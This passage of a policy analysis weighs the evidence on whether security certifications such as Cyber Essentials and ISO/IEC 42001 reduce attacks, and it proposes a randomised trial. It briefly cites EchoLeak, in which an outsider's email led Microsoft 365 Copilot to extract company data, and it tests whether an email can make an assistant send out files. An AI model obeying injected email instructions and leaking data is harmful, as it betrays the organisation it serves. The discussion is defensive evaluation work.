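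Several differences between the groups could combine to produce a number of that size. Suppose organisations without certificates are less careful, are larger, and are more likely to remember that they have insurance because they paid for it, and that each difference doubles their likelihood of claiming. They would then claim eight times as often, and a certificate that had no effect would appear to reduce claims by 87.5%. DSIT says that certificate holders may be more predisposed to good security. Anne W doesn't give the number of claims or describe the comparison group, so nobody outside the insurer can check these possibilities.

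The scheme probably prevents some claims, because its five controls block common attacks, but the number is uncertain. A certificate also doesn't rule out a serious breach. Cooper (2023), in the dissertation *Mind the security gap*, points to high-profile compromises at British organisations despite the scheme.

Even a large effect from Cyber Essentials would only weakly support management standards, because the scheme specifies technical measures and leaves management to the organisation. DSIT's survey included 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42%, or about 22, said they met only some of the scheme's technical controls. With so few organisations, the true share could be from about 30% to 55%. Some may have had good reasons for the gaps, but a hospital can't assume that a supplier with a security management certificate also installs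 its updates promptly.

### Testing the five controls on paper

In the tests led from Lancaster University, Such, Ciholas and colleagues examined whether the five controls would stop known software vulnerabilities. They designed networks for four hypothetical companies and drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of about 10,000. The controls fully or partly mitigated 135 (98.5%) of the 137 that could have affected the companies. DSIT's evaluation cites a similar result from 2015, in which 99% were mitigated with the controls and none without them.

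This design avoids selection bias because it compares the same four networks with and without the controls. But the companies were imaginary, and Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, point out that the researchers assumed they would install updates on time, which real companies often don't do. Real attackers are also selective and exploit only about 5% of vulnerabilities, which would be about seven of the 137 here. An attacker who knew about the controls would have a reason to look at the two vulnerabilities that the controls had no effect on.

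*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) started from 45 real breaches instead. It reconstructed each one as a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one, and marked the points where a control could have protected the organisation. Using real attacks is a clear improvement, but the protection is still hypothetical. An analyst can imagine a control that works perfectly, and the method doesn't include attacks on organisations that had the control and were breached anyway.

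### Which controls go with fewer losses

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, of real organisations facing real attackers. The studies contained 128 variables. Hardening, which means reducing what an attacker can reach, for example by closing unneeded ports, consistently had the strongest link with fewer incidents. The speed at which organisations installed security updates came second.

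One study, by the insurance broker Marsh, matched companies' answers to a questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that used hardening were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

| Control | Strength of the link with fewer claims |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Managing administrators' access | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers and servers | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
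| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Marsh tested each control separately, so a company that hardened its systems and did five other things well would have raised the scores of all six controls. Another of the studies shows how this can mislead. Companies with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for other companies. A second login step doesn't help restore encrypted files, and Woods and Seymour suggest that companies with multi-factor authentication were better at security in general.

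The low score for multi-factor authentication is surprising, because a study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. One of Woods and Seymour's explanations is that organisations roll it out inconsistently. If 1,950 of a hospital's 2,000 employees use it, an attacker can target the other 50. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk.

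A good management system organises work such as finding the 50 employees who were left out or getting updates installed within a week. But the studies in the review linked fewer losses to fast updates, not to having an update policy, and an auditor checks the hospital against its own policy. If that policy allows 90 days for an urgent update, the hospital can conform while attackers have three months to use the weakness.

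Direct evidence on governance is scarcer. In its 2023 report on data breaches, IBM ranked 26 factors by their link with the cost of a breach. Having an incident response team came fifth, board oversight 16th and appointing a chief information security officer 18th. IBM sells security services, the results are correlations, and data on breach costs can't establish whether governance prevents breaches. Woods and Seymour note that none of the industry studies went through ordinary peer review, though they find it reassuring that the best-supported measures can't easily be sold.

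Differences in organisations' size can also hide the effect of their security. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

These studies mostly measured insurance claims, breach costs, infected devices and hijacked accounts. None of them would have recorded an X-ray altered to mislead a machine-learning model.

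### A directive in Israel

Gandal and colleagues made one of the few serious attempts to separate cause from selection. They used an official survey of Israeli businesses with more than ten employees, which 2,020 of the 2,500 selected businesses answered. The survey asked which of 20 security precautions each firm used and whether it had dealt with a cyberattack in the past 12 months.

In the initial analysis, firms with more precautions had more attacks, probably because firms add precautions after an attack and because attractive targets both buy more security and draw more attackers. The researchers therefore looked for something that led firms to add precautions earlier. In June 2017 the Israeli government issued a directive on cyber defence, more than 140 pages long. Of the firms studied, 993 knew about it. Some implemented it fully, and the others partly or not at all.

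| | Implemented the directive fully | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of precautions | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Had to deal with an attack | 42% | 49% |

The method, called instrumental variables, attributes the difference in attacks to the difference in precautions. In its simplest form, it divides one by the other:

(42 − 49) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6.4

Each extra precaution would then lower the chance of an attack by about 6.4 percentage points. Gandal and colleagues also adjusted for firm size, industry and use of the internet. For large, high-revenue firms that used cloud services, they estimate that going from 13 precautions to 18 lowers the chance from 81% to 58%, or 4.6 points per precaution. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic precautions, such as encryption and a strong password policy, lowers the chance from 80% to 42%.

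The calculation is valid only if implementing the directive affects attacks solely through the number of precautions, which is doubtful. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant firms may also configure their firewalls better or answer fewer suspicious emails. Any resulting reduction in attacks would be wrongly counted as an effect of the 1.1 extra precautions.

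A hospital deciding whether to adopt a standard may learn more from the comparison of 42% with 49% than from the effect of each precaution, because following a long official directive resembles adopting a management standard. The comparison suggests a benefit of seven percentage points, or about one attack in seven. The true benefit could be smaller, since careful firms were probably more likely to implement the directive.

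The survey counted both successful attacks and attempts that a security team had to handle, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The results are therefore weak evidence about losses. A firm that improved its monitoring might also notice more attempts and appear to be worse off. The survey left out health, finance, education and agriculture.

### Hospitals that invest before and after a breach

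Angst and others (2017) studied American hospitals and distinguished symbolic adoption of security, which is mainly for appearance, from substantive adoption, which changes daily work. For example, a hospital that buys monitoring software but never reads its alerts has adopted it symbolically. Gandal and colleagues report that the study found greater security investment by hospitals was associated with more breaches.

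Timing may explain part of that association. Kwon and Johnson (2014), whom Gandal and colleagues also summarise, separated hospitals' security investments made before any breach from those made afterwards. Hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have one later. That result fits the view that security spending reduces breaches, but it may also reflect selection, since hospitals that invest early are probably careful in other ways too.

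Symbolic adoption is a particular danger with certificates because customers can see the certificate but not the daily security work. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certificate holders said they first joined Cyber Essentials mainly because government contracts required it. Some of them will have improved their security anyway, but others may have done only the minimum needed to pass.

### Two readings of the evidence

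The optimistic view is that management standards improve basic security, and that most attackers exploit basic weaknesses. The British government chose the five controls of Cyber Essentials after analysing attacks on several large organisations. Anne W writes that capable attackers had used ordinary techniques in each case, and that one or more of the five controls would have stopped them. The same may be true of many attacks on AI systems. An attacker who wants to poison a hospital's training images may find it easier to use a former employee's account than to invent a new poisoning technique.

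A pessimistic view is that process standards reward organisations for producing documents rather than for improving security. An organisation can pass its audits with software that is months out of date, and audited policies will not make a classifier read a manipulated scan correctly. Preparing evidence for auditors also leaves staff less time to test the model.

The evidence partly supports the optimistic reading for ordinary break-ins. Good, well-maintained controls probably reduce break-ins, and it takes management to maintain them. It is much less clear that certification makes an organisation maintain controls that it otherwise wouldn't. None of these studies provides evidence that certification helps against attacks that work through a model's ordinary inputs.

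Individual incidents can't show whether certification reduces attacks and losses. If certification halved the chance that an AI assistant has a serious flaw in a given year, from 40% to 20%, one in five certified assistants would still have one. Finding a flaw like EchoLeak, which let an outsider's email extract a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, in a certified product would disprove only the claim that certification guarantees security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certificate does not guarantee the security of any particular system. An uncertified product with no known flaws would be equally weak evidence about the effect of certification.

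### A trial that could decide between them

Researchers could settle much of this question with a randomised trial. Suppose 200 organisations that run their own models want help with ISO/IEC 42001. The researchers would choose 100 at random to start now, and the other 100 would start two years later. Random selection should make careful organisations about equally common in both groups. Independent testers would attack every organisation at the beginning and again after two years, without knowing which group it belongs to.

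| What the testers measure | If standards improve basic security | If standards mainly reward documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a junior employee's account can alter training data | Possible at fewer organisations | Little change |
| Time until staff notice a harmless planted change | Shorter | Little change |
| Whether an email can make an assistant send out a file | Less often, if organisations cut its permissions | Little change |
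| Share of doctored inputs that fool the model | Lower only where organisations also added a defence | Little change |

The last row would be the most informative for AI. If the early group's models withstood more doctored inputs, the risk assessments must have led managers to order better defences. If only the results in the first two rows improved, ISO/IEC 42001 would be useful mainly for applying ordinary security to AI projects.

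A trial of this size could detect a fairly large effect. If the testers could alter training data at 50% of the late group's organisations and 30% of the early group's, about 90 organisations per group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the researchers counted real attacks instead, they would need about 900 organisations per group for a year to detect a fall in serious incidents from 5% of organisations a year to 2.5%, and staff might never notice some attacks on models.

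A third group could receive the same money and time to carry out a short list of specific measures, such as restricting write access, removing unneeded permissions from assistants and testing the model every quarter. If this group did better than the early group, regulators would have a good reason to require such measures instead of management systems.

Testing could itself improve security in the trial's late group, which would make certification look less useful than it is. For example, if the testers found that anyone on the network could alter a hospital's training images, they would have to tell the hospital, even if it was in the late group. The researchers could reduce this problem by adding to the late group some organisations that the testers attack only at the end.

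A cheaper but less reliable method is to study companies that get a certificate only because a government starts to require one from its suppliers. Researchers could compare these companies' insurance claims before and after the requirement with those of similar companies that sell to private customers. This would show how certification affects companies that had to get it, which a government needs to know before making it compulsory. Insurers hold most of the necessary data, and would have to publish the number of claims and the size of each group as well as the percentage.
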